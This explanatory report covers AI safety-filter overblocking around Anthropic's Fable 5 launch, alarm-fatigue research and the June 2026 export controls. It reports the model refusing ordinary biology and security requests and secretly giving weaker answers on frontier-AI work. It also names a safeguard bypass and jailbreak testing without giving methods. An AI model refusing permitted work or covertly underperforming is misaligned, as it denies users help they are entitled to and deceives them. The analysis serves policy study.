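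Organisations that compare AI models had the same problem. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, a testing company, had nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions refused, while Artificial Analysis, another tester, had about 8% of its more varied tasks switched to Opus 4.8. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions and 56% when Vals AI counted refusals as failures. Correct answers from Opus 4.8 therefore accounted for about 37 percentage points, so wrongly blocking an exam question did little harm if the user had the fallback. The loss is probably larger on long research tasks, where Fable 5 has a bigger advantage over Opus 4.8.

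Mike Famulare, who models diseases at an institute within the Gates Foundation, reported that the filter switched models when his only input was "hello!". According to Anthropic's help page, the classifiers also read files, stored memories and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. Famulare said no files were involved, however. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz complained that the filter treated the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk. Clinicians were evidently affected too, since Anthropic later promised that healthcare professionals would get more help with clinical tasks.

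Security researchers had similar complaints. According to *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026), Valentina Palmiotti of IBM told followers that Fable 5 refused even to read a blog post that touched on security. Matt Suiche, another security specialist, said that asking for secure code was enough to get a user downgraded. He still defended the approach, arguing that it was better to start with a filter that caught too many people and relax it later. Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

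The cybersecurity filter became stricter before it was relaxed. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after a government order had taken it offline, it had a new classifier that flagged more harmless coding and debugging. Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked more than 99% of attempts to bypass the safeguards with one particular technique, but that figure does not show how many harmful requests get through overall.

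### Why nearly every blocked request is harmless

Most people who ask about biology are not planning an attack, and this has a large effect on what any filter catches. Suppose users send a million biology requests and one in 10,000 is harmful, so that 100 are harmful and 999,900 are harmless. Suppose also that a broad filter blocks 99% of the harmful requests and 90% of the harmless ones. It will stop 99 harmful requests and about 900,000 harmless ones, so 99.99% of the requests it blocks are harmless. (These numbers are illustrative. Anthropic has not published the real ones.)

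Even with a much better filter, most blocked requests would be harmless. If it caught the same 99 harmful requests but blocked only one harmless request in 1,000, it would block about 1,000 harmless requests, and 91% of its blocks would be mistakes. For half of its blocks to be correct, it could block only about one harmless request in 10,000.

The share of harmless requests that the filter blocks is a more useful measure of its quality than the share of its blocks that are mistaken. Even a well-made filter can have a high share of mistaken blocks, as with the false alarms in Barnett's model. In the outside test in June, the filter blocked all 15 harmless school biology requests.

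### The August revision

On 7 August Anthropic announced a new biology classifier. Its researchers had rewritten the rules for what the classifier should block, describing harmless uses in more detail, and had asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. They then retrained the classifier on new examples. In the company's tests, the new classifier reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%, and users could expect far fewer interruptions when they asked about symptoms, lab results or coursework.

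Anthropic described the 85% figure in two ways. The August announcement applied it to biology-related fallbacks across the company's products, while *Made with Fable 5.1*, published on 1 September, applied it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The narrower description fits better, because requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic said that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

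Anthropic also defines a false positive more narrowly than a scientist might, counting only blocked requests that fall outside the topics the classifier is meant to block. A vaccine researcher's question about growing a virus falls within those topics, so blocking it counts as a success even though the researcher means no harm. Anthropic can therefore reduce false positives, by this measure, without helping the professionals who have the most to gain from the model.

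The bigger gap in the evidence is that Anthropic did not report what share of harmful requests the revised filter misses. It said it had verified that the classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content. A developer can block fewer harmless requests by moving the cut-off, which lets more harmful requests through, or by making the classifier better at telling the two kinds apart. Anthropic says its classifier got better at this, but either change would reduce fallbacks, so a fall in fallbacks alone doesn't confirm it.

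The table continues the example of a million requests. It assumes that risk scores for harmless and harmful requests follow bell curves of equal width, and that the revised filter blocks 85% fewer harmless requests than the broad one.

| Filter | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests caught | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad filter | about 900,000 | 99 | 1 |
| Same classifier, cut-off moved | about 135,000 | 48 | 52 |
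| Better classifier | about 135,000 | 95 | 5 |

Both revised filters free about 765,000 harmless requests. The better classifier adds four misses, or one for every 191,000 requests freed, while moving only the cut-off adds 51, or one for every 15,000. If a wrongly blocked request wastes $1 of its user's time, the revision is worthwhile when each extra miss does less than $191,000 of expected harm with the better classifier, or less than $15,000 with only the cut-off moved. One missed request usually falls far short of causing a catastrophe, since Anthropic expected a novice to need dozens of answers. But nobody outside the company can do this calculation for the real filter without a miss rate.

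There is more evidence about the cybersecurity filters. Before launch, outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short test. These were determined attempts to break a different filter, so the results do not give a miss rate for biology.

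### The safeguard users could not see

One of Fable 5's safeguards worked without notice. The original system card, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), described measures to limit the model's help with "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models, such as building the systems that train them. Fable 5 would still answer, but less well. Anthropic could do this by altering the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity as it worked or slightly retraining it. The company estimated this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

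Anthropic said it worried that Fable 5 would speed up other developers, who might build equally dangerous models without equal safeguards. This applies the displacement argument to customers. The argument is also convenient for Anthropic, because acting on it would slow down its competitors.

Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the secret restriction "appalling". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for the research it was hindering elsewhere. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopolistic behaviour.

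Within about two days, Anthropic apologised and said that flagged requests would now visibly switch to Opus 4.8. In an explanation that Willison reproduced, Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. Anthropic said it could target an invisible one more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false positives. It now considered choosing an invisible safeguard "the wrong tradeoff", and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

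By this account, secrecy reduced the number of wrongly blocked requests, but it also meant that users could not report them. Outsiders could not check the estimate that the safeguard affected 0.03% of requests. Anyone who got a poor answer about machine learning had reason to wonder whether Anthropic had weakened it on purpose, so the safeguard could reduce trust in many more answers than it affected.

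After the reversal, Anthropic no longer hid the restriction but kept it in place. Willison wanted Anthropic to remove it entirely. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the system card on the forum LessWrong, calls the hidden version a serious mistake but defends Anthropic's right to refuse help with frontier models, even if part of the motive is competitive.

### The argument from safeguard fatigue

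Safeguard fatigue is the loss of patience with, or attention to, safeguards that are triggered too often by harmless cases. The argument is that a filter's drawbacks grow over time because people react to it. Some users move to a less careful developer, and others look for ways around the filter. Those who stay press the company to loosen its rules, perhaps further than is safe. Defenders, who need the blocked abilities most, lose a useful tool. If this is right, a very wide safety margin can eventually leave people less safe than a moderate one.

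The evidence that users left Fable 5 because of its filters is weak. There are no public figures on how many left or where they went. Automatic fallback probably kept some users, since it moved them to another Claude model without any effort. Claburn quotes the founder of a service that helps people strip safeguards from models, who predicted that the public would not accept such central control in the long run. The founder offered no numbers and has a business that depends on that prediction.

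No one has published data on how often harmless users seek workarounds. Some rewording is normal, and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* advises people to edit a blocked message and try again. But if thousands of biologists learn to rephrase their questions until one gets through, their traffic may start to resemble an attacker's, which would make attackers harder to spot. Anthropic also charges for some requests that its filters block before the model answers, including biology requests, to discourage organised attacks on the safeguards. Harmless users can therefore be charged for wrongly blocked requests, which gives them another reason for impatience.

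Pressure for looser rules is easier to document. The backlash over the hidden safeguard led Anthropic to change its policy within days. When the company released Fable 5.1 in September, it presented the changes to safeguards, price and data retention as a response to customer feedback. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) suggested that this could become the new pattern for releases, with developers having to address customers' concerns as well as offer a more intelligent model.

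Anthropic told users of its coding tool to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards. Part of that reduction came from a rule change that let users ask the model to find software flaws, though not to write code that exploits them. Anthropic loosened the rules after people complained, but this does not show that the rules became too loose. Anthropic had said at launch that it would narrow the filters, so some of the change would have happened without pressure.

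The filters held back legitimate security and biology work, but nobody has counted the software flaws that went unrepaired or the experiments that started late because of them. Anthropic describes much of the high-risk work it blocks as part of a security professional's daily routine. Even after the September update, penetration testing and searching compiled software for flaws went to weaker models. In biology, Anthropic reported that its protein designers had used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold, which gives some idea of what outside researchers were missing.

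The Fable 5 record supports the claim that blocked users push back, but doesn't show whether their fatigue makes anyone less safe. Direct measurements of fatigue come from older alarm systems, including those in hospitals.

### Narrower filters and verified access

Defenders of the launch can reply that most of these problems were temporary, and that two months of excessive blocking is acceptable if the filter then improves by 85%. Anthropic could also learn from the model's traffic during that time, because it required businesses to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days, partly to find and reduce false positives. But this requirement led the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, to decline to run its verified evaluations, because it did not want to hand over its private questions.

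Better classifiers can shrink the safety margin, but they cannot solve the problem of dual-use requests. A vaccine researcher and an attacker may send identical requests, which a filter cannot distinguish from the text alone. Anthropic wrote that in cybersecurity, what matters is who is doing the work and under what authority. With verified access, the developer checks these facts about a person or organisation and then relaxes the filters for them.

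Lifting a filter only for verified scientists works by changing the base rate. If one request in 10,000 is harmful among the general public but only one in a million among verified scientists, lifting the filter for the scientists lets through a hundredth as many harmful requests per million as lifting it for the public. The benefit per request is also larger, because the scientists need the blocked abilities. The remaining dangers are a malicious insider or a stolen account, and either could be worse than an ordinary miss because the filters are already off.

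Verification also takes time and excludes some people. In June, Anthropic said that some biomedical researchers and companies would get access "in the coming weeks". In August, Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* still described life science research as blocked in the company's most capable model and promised news of an access programme soon. By 1 September, the company had enrolled its first participants, in partnership with the US government. Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, while students, small clinics and laboratories abroad had to wait.

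Security professionals could already apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, but in September it still covered only weaker models, and Anthropic planned to add Mythos-class models later. OpenAI runs a similar scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Anthropic kept its own arrangement for Fable 5.2 in November. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* states that many biology and cybersecurity queries still go to less capable models, and invites teams whose legitimate work suffers to apply for adjusted safeguards.

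## Tornado warnings and hospital alarms: what repeated false alarms do

Critics who accused Anthropic of crying wolf over Claude Mythos Preview assumed that a false alarm makes people less likely to heed the next true one. Researchers have tested that assumption on tornado warnings and hospital monitors, where false alarms happen often enough to be counted. People may ignore an alarm because they no longer believe the warner, or because they hear the signal so often that they stop noticing it. The second problem, habituation, can occur even when every alarm is correct.

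### Tornado warnings and deaths

The US National Weather Service warns the public when a tornado seems imminent or has formed. About three-quarters of its tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in effect. Forecasters call this share the false-alarm ratio, and it varies from place to place.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) studied US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 and found that, with other factors held constant, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with higher false-alarm ratios. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%. The pattern held when they measured the ratio over different areas and periods.

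This is serious but indirect evidence that repeated false alarms lead to deaths. Simmons and Sutter had records of casualties but not of who heard a warning and ignored it. Some other feature of areas with many false alarms could explain part of the result.

They also estimated that false alarms and warning time had effects of about the same size. If that is right, the Weather Service was already close to the best balance. Its false warnings did harm, but it could not have reduced casualties by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by doing the reverse. Forecasters later raised their threshold for issuing warnings anyway. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that they now issue fewer false alarms but miss more tornadoes, and that Simmons saw merit in the change.

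False warnings also take up people's time, which counts towards the cost of acting (S) rather than lost credibility (K). *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings* estimates that Americans spent an average of 234 million hours a year, worth $2.7 billion, under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004.

### Surveys of who takes shelter

For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 people after 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010, within about a month of each event, and asked what they had done. For every ten percentage points higher a county's false-alarm ratio was, the odds that people there took any protective action were about 18% lower, and the odds that they sheltered instead of doing nothing were about 39% lower.

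Yet the same people had little idea how common false alarms were. About 65% rated their frequency at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although the official ratio was above 50% in most areas. Once the researchers controlled for other factors, the official ratio did not predict what people believed about false alarms, and that belief did not predict whether they acted. If people hadn't noticed the false alarms, it is hard to see how a loss of trust could have changed their behaviour. Experience may have shaped their habits without their keeping count. Or the 17 counties may have differed in some other way, which is hard to rule out because the 804 interviews provide only about 17 separate false-alarm ratios to compare. The response rate was only 11%, and Trainor and colleagues urged caution.

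In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) found that county false-alarm ratios did not predict whether people reported taking protective action. They used four online surveys with 4,162 participants across the southeastern United States. The published significance levels imply that a ten-point rise in the ratio could have lowered the odds of acting by at most about 3% in one pair of surveys and 6% in the other. Those limits are far below the 18% drop that Trainor and colleagues found, so the two results conflict.

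The surveys may have understated the effect because their measure of false alarms was noisy, and noise tends to obscure real differences. Each county's false-alarm ratio was based on an average of only about 13 warnings in five years, and about 30% of participants lived in counties where every warning had been false.

People who *thought* false alarms were common were slightly more likely to report taking action, with the odds rising by about 8% for every ten-point increase in the false alarm rate they perceived. After a false alarm, 58% expected to be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, while 38% expected to second-guess them. Participants also reported more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than under a warning, and no more anger. These answers don't suggest that the public has lost patience, though what people expect to do is weak evidence of what they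 will do.

Other studies link false alarms to weaker responses. PreventionWeb summarises a flood study in which people who thought false alarms were common were less likely to evacuate, though the effect was weaker among those who felt positively about false alarms. Lim and colleagues also describe work by Ripberger and others in which both false alarms and missed tornadoes reduced trust in the Weather Service, which in turn reduced people's intention to respond. Forecasters who raise the warning threshold to protect their credibility can therefore lose some of it when they miss tornadoes.

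### An experiment with icy roads

An experiment, unlike a survey, can assign people to receive many or few false alarms. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had participants decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. LeClerc's doctoral dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), gives the details. The analysis covered 354 students, each of whom made 60 decisions. Salting cost $1,000 in play money, and failing to salt on a freezing night cost $5,000, so under the S/H rule participants should salt when the chance of freezing is above 20%.

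Most participants received advice from a computer. The researchers varied how likely freezing had to be before the computer recommended salting, which changed how often it gave false alarms and how often it missed a freeze. A compliance score of 1 means the advice had no influence, and higher scores mean people followed it more.

| Chance of freezing at which the computer advised salting | False alarms | Freezing nights without a warning, out of 18 | Trust, from 1 to 6 | Compliance score |
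|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38 of 56 (68%) | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 29 of 45 (64%) | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 18 of 30 (60%) | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 8 of 15 (53%) | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

People followed the advice less at the 10% setting than at 20%, a cry-wolf effect under controlled conditions. But at the 40% setting, which had the fewest false alarms, they trusted the forecasts most and followed the advice least. LeClerc suspects that the missed freezing nights discouraged them from following it. Setting the warning threshold to maximise stated trust could make it too high to be useful.

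Telling people the probability of freezing worked better than reducing false alarms. With the computer set at 20%, adding the probability lowered the average expected cost of a decision from $1,050 to $991 and raised the compliance score from 1.11 to 1.20. Reducing false alarms by raising the setting to 30%, without giving probabilities, lowered the cost only to $1,033, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

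The experiment tested only false-alarm ratios from 53% to 68%, and nobody's life was at stake. It shows that false alarms can reduce compliance, but not by how much in a real emergency.

### Hospital monitors

Bedside monitors trigger an alarm when a patient's heart rhythm, blood pressure or another measurement crosses a limit. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm in five adult intensive care units at a San Francisco hospital for 31 days. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent messages on a screen, but staff heard 187 alarms per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

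Nurses with research training then checked 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms, of six kinds, and judged 88.8% of them false. That figure does not apply to all 2.5 million alarms. Many of the correct alarms needed no response. Of 168 that correctly detected ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to treat.

The share of false alarms depends heavily on the monitors and on what researchers count. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites a study in which only 15.3% of alarms were false. But whether an alarm calls for action matters more to a nurse than whether it is false, and most hospital alarms are a distraction because they don't call for any.

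Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure how staff responded. Christopher Bonafide and colleagues measured responses at a children's hospital, using 210 hours of video and about 5,000 alarms. The Hospitalist reports that 13% of alarms in intensive care and 1% on an ordinary ward called for action. Nurses who had recently heard more alarms that needed no action took longer to reach the bedside. The researchers' paper, *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, describes similar results from laboratory experiments, in which people quickly learned to ignore unreliable alarms or respond to them more slowly. But a hospital shift with many alarms is probably also a busy one, so workload may explain some of the nurses' delay.

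Slow responses are not always dangerous, because nurses can often tell which alarms matter. HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017) describes a later video study of 38 nurses and 100 patients in Philadelphia. Half of the 11,745 alarms went unanswered for at least 10.4 minutes, but nurses reached the 50 critical ones in about a minute on average. They responded more slowly towards the end of the working day.

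The evidence that alarm fatigue harms patients comes mostly from individual cases, which show that it can hurt patients but not how often it does. Drew and colleagues describe a death publicised in 2010. A monitor had sounded several low-heart-rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped, but none of the staff remembered hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed. *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* draws on interviews with intensive care nurses, one of whom describes a colleague who missed a sudden fall in blood pressure because someone had silenced the alarm. The patient survived but recovered less well than hoped.

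### Disbelief and habituation

Almost all the alarms in the Philadelphia study were valid, but nurses responded slowly because too many of the alarms could wait. Better evidence that each alarm is correct would not solve that problem. Fewer alarms, or a distinctive sound for the urgent ones, might.

Disbelieving an alarm is different from getting used to it. Nautilus reports on Carnation, a town whose warning siren has gone off falsely several times. One resident said a new alarm would probably still send a rush of panic through her, but she would wait to find out whether it was real. Making the siren louder would not help, because she has stopped trusting it.

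A single false alarm can change what people believe about the warner, whereas habituation needs repetition. *Weathering Climate Change* (Surendra, Cole and Harigaya, 2025) reports an experiment in which farmers revised their beliefs about a forecast's accuracy after false alarms. K measures this loss of belief. Safeguard fatigue is closer to habituation, though it also includes annoyance.

### How far this carries over to AI

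Developers have raised too few public alarms about whole models for people to become habituated to them. But each alarm can affect a developer's reputation more because the record is so short. Suppose an observer initially expects half of a company's alarms to be correct, and gives that expectation the same weight as one correct alarm and one false one. A first false alarm then lowers the expected share of correct alarms from 50% to 33%. If the observer starts with the same expectation for a forecaster who has since been correct in five of 20 warnings, another false alarm lowers the share only from 27% to 26%. Tornado research may therefore understate the damage from a company's first false alarm.

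The Weather Service also has no product to sell, yet about 35% of the people Trainor and colleagues interviewed defined a false alarm as a warning given without good reason, and a few said forecasters had lied. People who trusted their local forecasters more thought false alarms were rarer. An AI company that gains publicity or political influence from a warning gives the public more reason to suspect dishonesty, so K is probably higher for a company than for a public agency with the same record.

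K may also differ between audiences. Most of the public has to rely on the company's past record, but a government that can test a model in its own laboratory does not. Residents usually find out within an hour whether a tornado came, but the public may never learn whether a withheld model was dangerous.

Requests blocked by a safeguard, such as the biology questions that Claude Fable 5 refused, are much more like hospital alarms than tornado warnings, because they are frequent and mostly harmless. But users cannot ignore a filter that withholds an answer the way a nurse can ignore a monitor, so fatigue is more likely to make them push back than stop paying attention. Any staff who review flagged conversations are more like the nurse, since they could miss a real attack among thousands of harmless requests.

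Hospitals have also found a partial remedy in adjusting alarms to individual patients, which resembles giving verified scientists looser filters. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* cites research in which alarm fatigue declined after nurses learned to manage alarms and set limits for each patient. Uniform limits trigger many alarms for patients whose normal readings are unusual.

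### Adding lost credibility to the rule

With lost credibility included, the cut-off was (S + K)/(H + K) if acting prevents all the harm. If acting prevents only a share e, because rivals will supply the same ability, it is cheaper than doing nothing when

p > (S + K)/(eH + K).

The table gives the cut-off for S = 1 and H = 1,000.

| Credibility lost per false alarm (K) | Acting prevents all the harm (e = 1) | Acting prevents a tenth (e = 0.1) |
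|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 2% |
| 9 | 1% | 9.2% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 34% |

With illustrative values of K = 9 and e = 0.1, the developer should act only when the chance of danger is above about 9%. The weather and hospital studies did not measure K for AI warnings, and their results cannot simply be converted into it. An experiment could come closer to measuring K by showing people different records of past AI warnings and then counting how many would support a costly precaution after a new warning.

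K can be interpreted as the drop in the chance that others will heed a later, correct warning, multiplied by the harm they would prevent by heeding it. In the example, a developer acting alone prevents 100 of the 1,000 in harm. If governments and rivals would prevent the other 900 by heeding a warning, and a false alarm makes them one percentage point less likely to do so, K is 9. This assumes that such a warning will certainly be needed. If the chance of that is only one in ten, K is 0.9 and the cut-off is about 2%.

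On this interpretation, K grows with the size of the catastrophe. Defenders of low thresholds cannot dismiss credibility just because H is enormous, since a larger H also makes the next warning more valuable. If K stays at 0.9% of H and e is 0.1, the cut-off never falls below about 8%, however large H becomes. But credibility has value only if the developer eventually uses it, so a company that never raises an alarm in order to protect its reputation gains no safety from it.

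*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) models warnings on the assumption that fewer people respond when forecasters warn at lower probabilities. In one case, acting cost 1% of the possible loss, so the ordinary rule would be to warn when the probability reached 1%. When confident forecasts were fairly common and people only mildly disliked false alarms, the best threshold was about 30%, and using it more than halved the expected cost.

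When events were rare and people strongly disliked false alarms, raising the threshold reduced the expected cost by less than 5%. Such people responded only to near-certain warnings, which forecasters could rarely give. AI catastrophes may be closer to this case. If so, waiting for nearly conclusive evidence would do little to make warnings more effective, and it would be better to make each false alarm less damaging.

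### Making a false alarm less damaging

Explaining the reason for a warning may help. Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026) reports that research on natural hazards generally finds that false alarms do not make people less likely to respond if they understand why the warning was issued. An AI developer could publish what its tests found, what it is still unsure about and what evidence would lead it to lift the precaution.

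Stating the probability has more direct experimental support. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* reports experiments in which more people chose to protect themselves when forecasts gave probabilities than when they only recommended an action. Those recommendations conveyed false certainty, which made them more vulnerable to the cry-wolf effect. Combining a probability with a recommendation captured most of the benefits of both. A follow-up found little evidence that explaining how the risk figures led to the recommendation could replace the figures.

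A day without a tornado does less to discredit a forecast that gave a 20% chance of one than a warning that gave no probability. Anthropic also acknowledged its doubts when it activated safeguards for Claude Opus 4, but it did not publish a probability that observers could later check against its record.

Low probabilities can also discourage people from acting when they should. In LeClerc's earlier road-salting experiments, participants who saw that the chance of freezing was about 17% to 23% salted less often than those who saw only a forecast temperature, even though salting was the cheaper choice. AI developers may want others to act on much lower probabilities, such as 2%. They would need to explain why so small a chance justifies a precaution, and say in advance that most such alarms will be false.

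## The June 2026 export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government imposed export controls that led the company to withdraw the model for all users. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), this was the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. OpenAI and Anthropic had themselves raised the alarm about GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview, respectively, before release, but this time a government raised it about a model already in public use, and the developer disagreed.

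### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Fable 5 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5, on 9 June. Within two days, researchers at Amazon found a way to bypass some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up the bypass with White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so, but also said he was worried about the hacking skills of every company's frontier models, according to people familiar with Amazon. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also contacted officials.

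Accounts of 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat.

The formal order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. From then on, the company needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model. US export rules treat giving a controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

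On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a stricter cybersecurity classifier. Fable 5 had been public for three days before it became unavailable for about 18 days.

### The government's reasons

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in the order that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic complained that the order did not explain the concern in any detail.

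Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the decision before Congress in July. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". S&P Global (2026) reports that no other agencies had formally reviewed the order and that Kessler said the rules did not require them to. When asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing body.

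Unnamed sources gave Axios other reasons. One official said that no other model surpassed the bar Mythos had set, and that the administration needed to review anything at that level or above so that security agencies could prepare. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the order would never have come if the company had moved to fix the bypass or pause access.

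The bypass may have been partly an opportunity to impose controls that some officials already wanted. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5's release. Anthropic and the government had agreed that 111 organisations, many of them overseas, could use Mythos, and Anthropic had then added about 50 more. Officials suspected that one, a South Korean telecoms company, had ties to China.

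### Whether it was a false alarm

The dispute was over whether the bypass gave Fable 5's users access to the underlying model's hacking abilities. Few people disputed that this model was dangerous without safeguards.

Anthropic tested this by giving other models the same tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws that Amazon's report described Fable 5 finding. Every model Anthropic tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the report's one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. If these results are right, e in the S/(eH) rule was close to zero, because the order did almost nothing to keep the demonstrated ability from foreign spies, who could get it from a Chinese model.

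But the comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers produced, and the bypass may allow more than that. Anthropic says the bypass exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos-class models. To confirm that, testers would have to try the bypass on tasks that only a Mythos-class model can do.

CAISI may have run tests of this kind. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested both the original and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is the closest thing the public has to a government assessment of the safeguards, and Anthropic is its only source. It is also hard to reconcile with Kessler's testimony, since he named CAISI as the source of the government's assessments. CAISI may have formed its view of the safeguards after 12 June, or its earlier assessment may have concerned the model without them.

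Outside experts mostly sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents, which she considered ordinary defensive work. She is independent of Anthropic, but Anthropic showed her the report. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company's position, which is evidence of opinion in the field but does not replace a published test.

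One report suggests otherwise. Fortune (2026) relays a claim by unnamed sources cited by Semafor that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used the bypass. Even if the group had, the danger depends on what it gained, which would be little if weaker models could do the same work.

Anthropic also objected to the standard of evidence, arguing in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that if one narrow bypass justified a recall, no developer could release a new model. Testers can find a narrow bypass in almost any model with safeguards, so finding one hardly changes the odds that a particular model is dangerous. Government officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts say are impossible at present.

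The alarm about the bypass was therefore probably false, although most of the evidence comes from the company that benefits from that conclusion. The first response was easier to defend than the length of the suspension. On 12 June officials had a new report about a very capable model and might reasonably have wanted a few days to check it. Anthropic told them that day that other models could do the same things, which government testers could have checked quickly. Each further day of suspension did more harm, and the case for it weakened unless the testers found something worse.

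### Who paid

Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. They all lost access but could still use Anthropic's other models, so their loss was the difference between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. The launch filters had affected fewer than 5% of sessions, so 18 days without Fable 5 disrupted at least about as many sessions as a year of those filters would have.

Approved defenders lost access to Mythos 5. Some US organisations waited two weeks to regain it, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other partners in the US and abroad. There are no public figures on how many repairs this delayed. The delay could have helped attackers, because anyone else who finds a flaw can exploit it until it is repaired.

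Amazon's warning went against its own financial interests. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, and the Miami Herald reports that the cutoff also affected Amazon's cloud business, which runs Anthropic's models. Amazon therefore had less to gain from exaggerating than a developer that gets publicity from warning about its own model.

Estimates of Anthropic's loss rely on forecasts. FutureSearch modelled the company's finances while the controls were in force and again after the government lifted them. Between the two forecasts, its pessimistic estimate of Anthropic's value 90 days ahead rose from about $627 billion to about $720 billion, while its median estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. Its forecast date for Anthropic's stock market listing moved from December to November 2026. On these figures, the controls mainly made a very bad outcome more likely, and much of that effect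 disappeared when they ended.

It is harder to tell whether customers moved to rivals. The best public data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models. KrASIA's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions* reports that in the last week of June, OpenRouter users processed 25 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) with Chinese models. That was more than double the number at the end of May and 78% more than they processed with US models.

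But the rise had other causes. Chinese models had overtaken US ones several times since February, and the comparison with May includes almost two weeks before the order. Fortune (2026) reports that the four most-used models on OpenRouter in the week of the order were all Chinese. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* gives cost as the simplest explanation. OpenAI's and Google's shares shrank in June, although their models would have been natural replacements for Fable 5. Fable 5 had also been public for only three days, so it had few settled customers to lose. The data are compatible with some competitive displacement but do not show how much the ban caused.

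The longest-lasting downside was that, after Fable 5 returned, the new classifier blocked more of its users' harmless requests. According to Anthropic, the bypass had given attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere. If so, the extra blocking prevented almost no harm, and its main benefit was helping to end the ban.

### Grading a bypass by how much it adds

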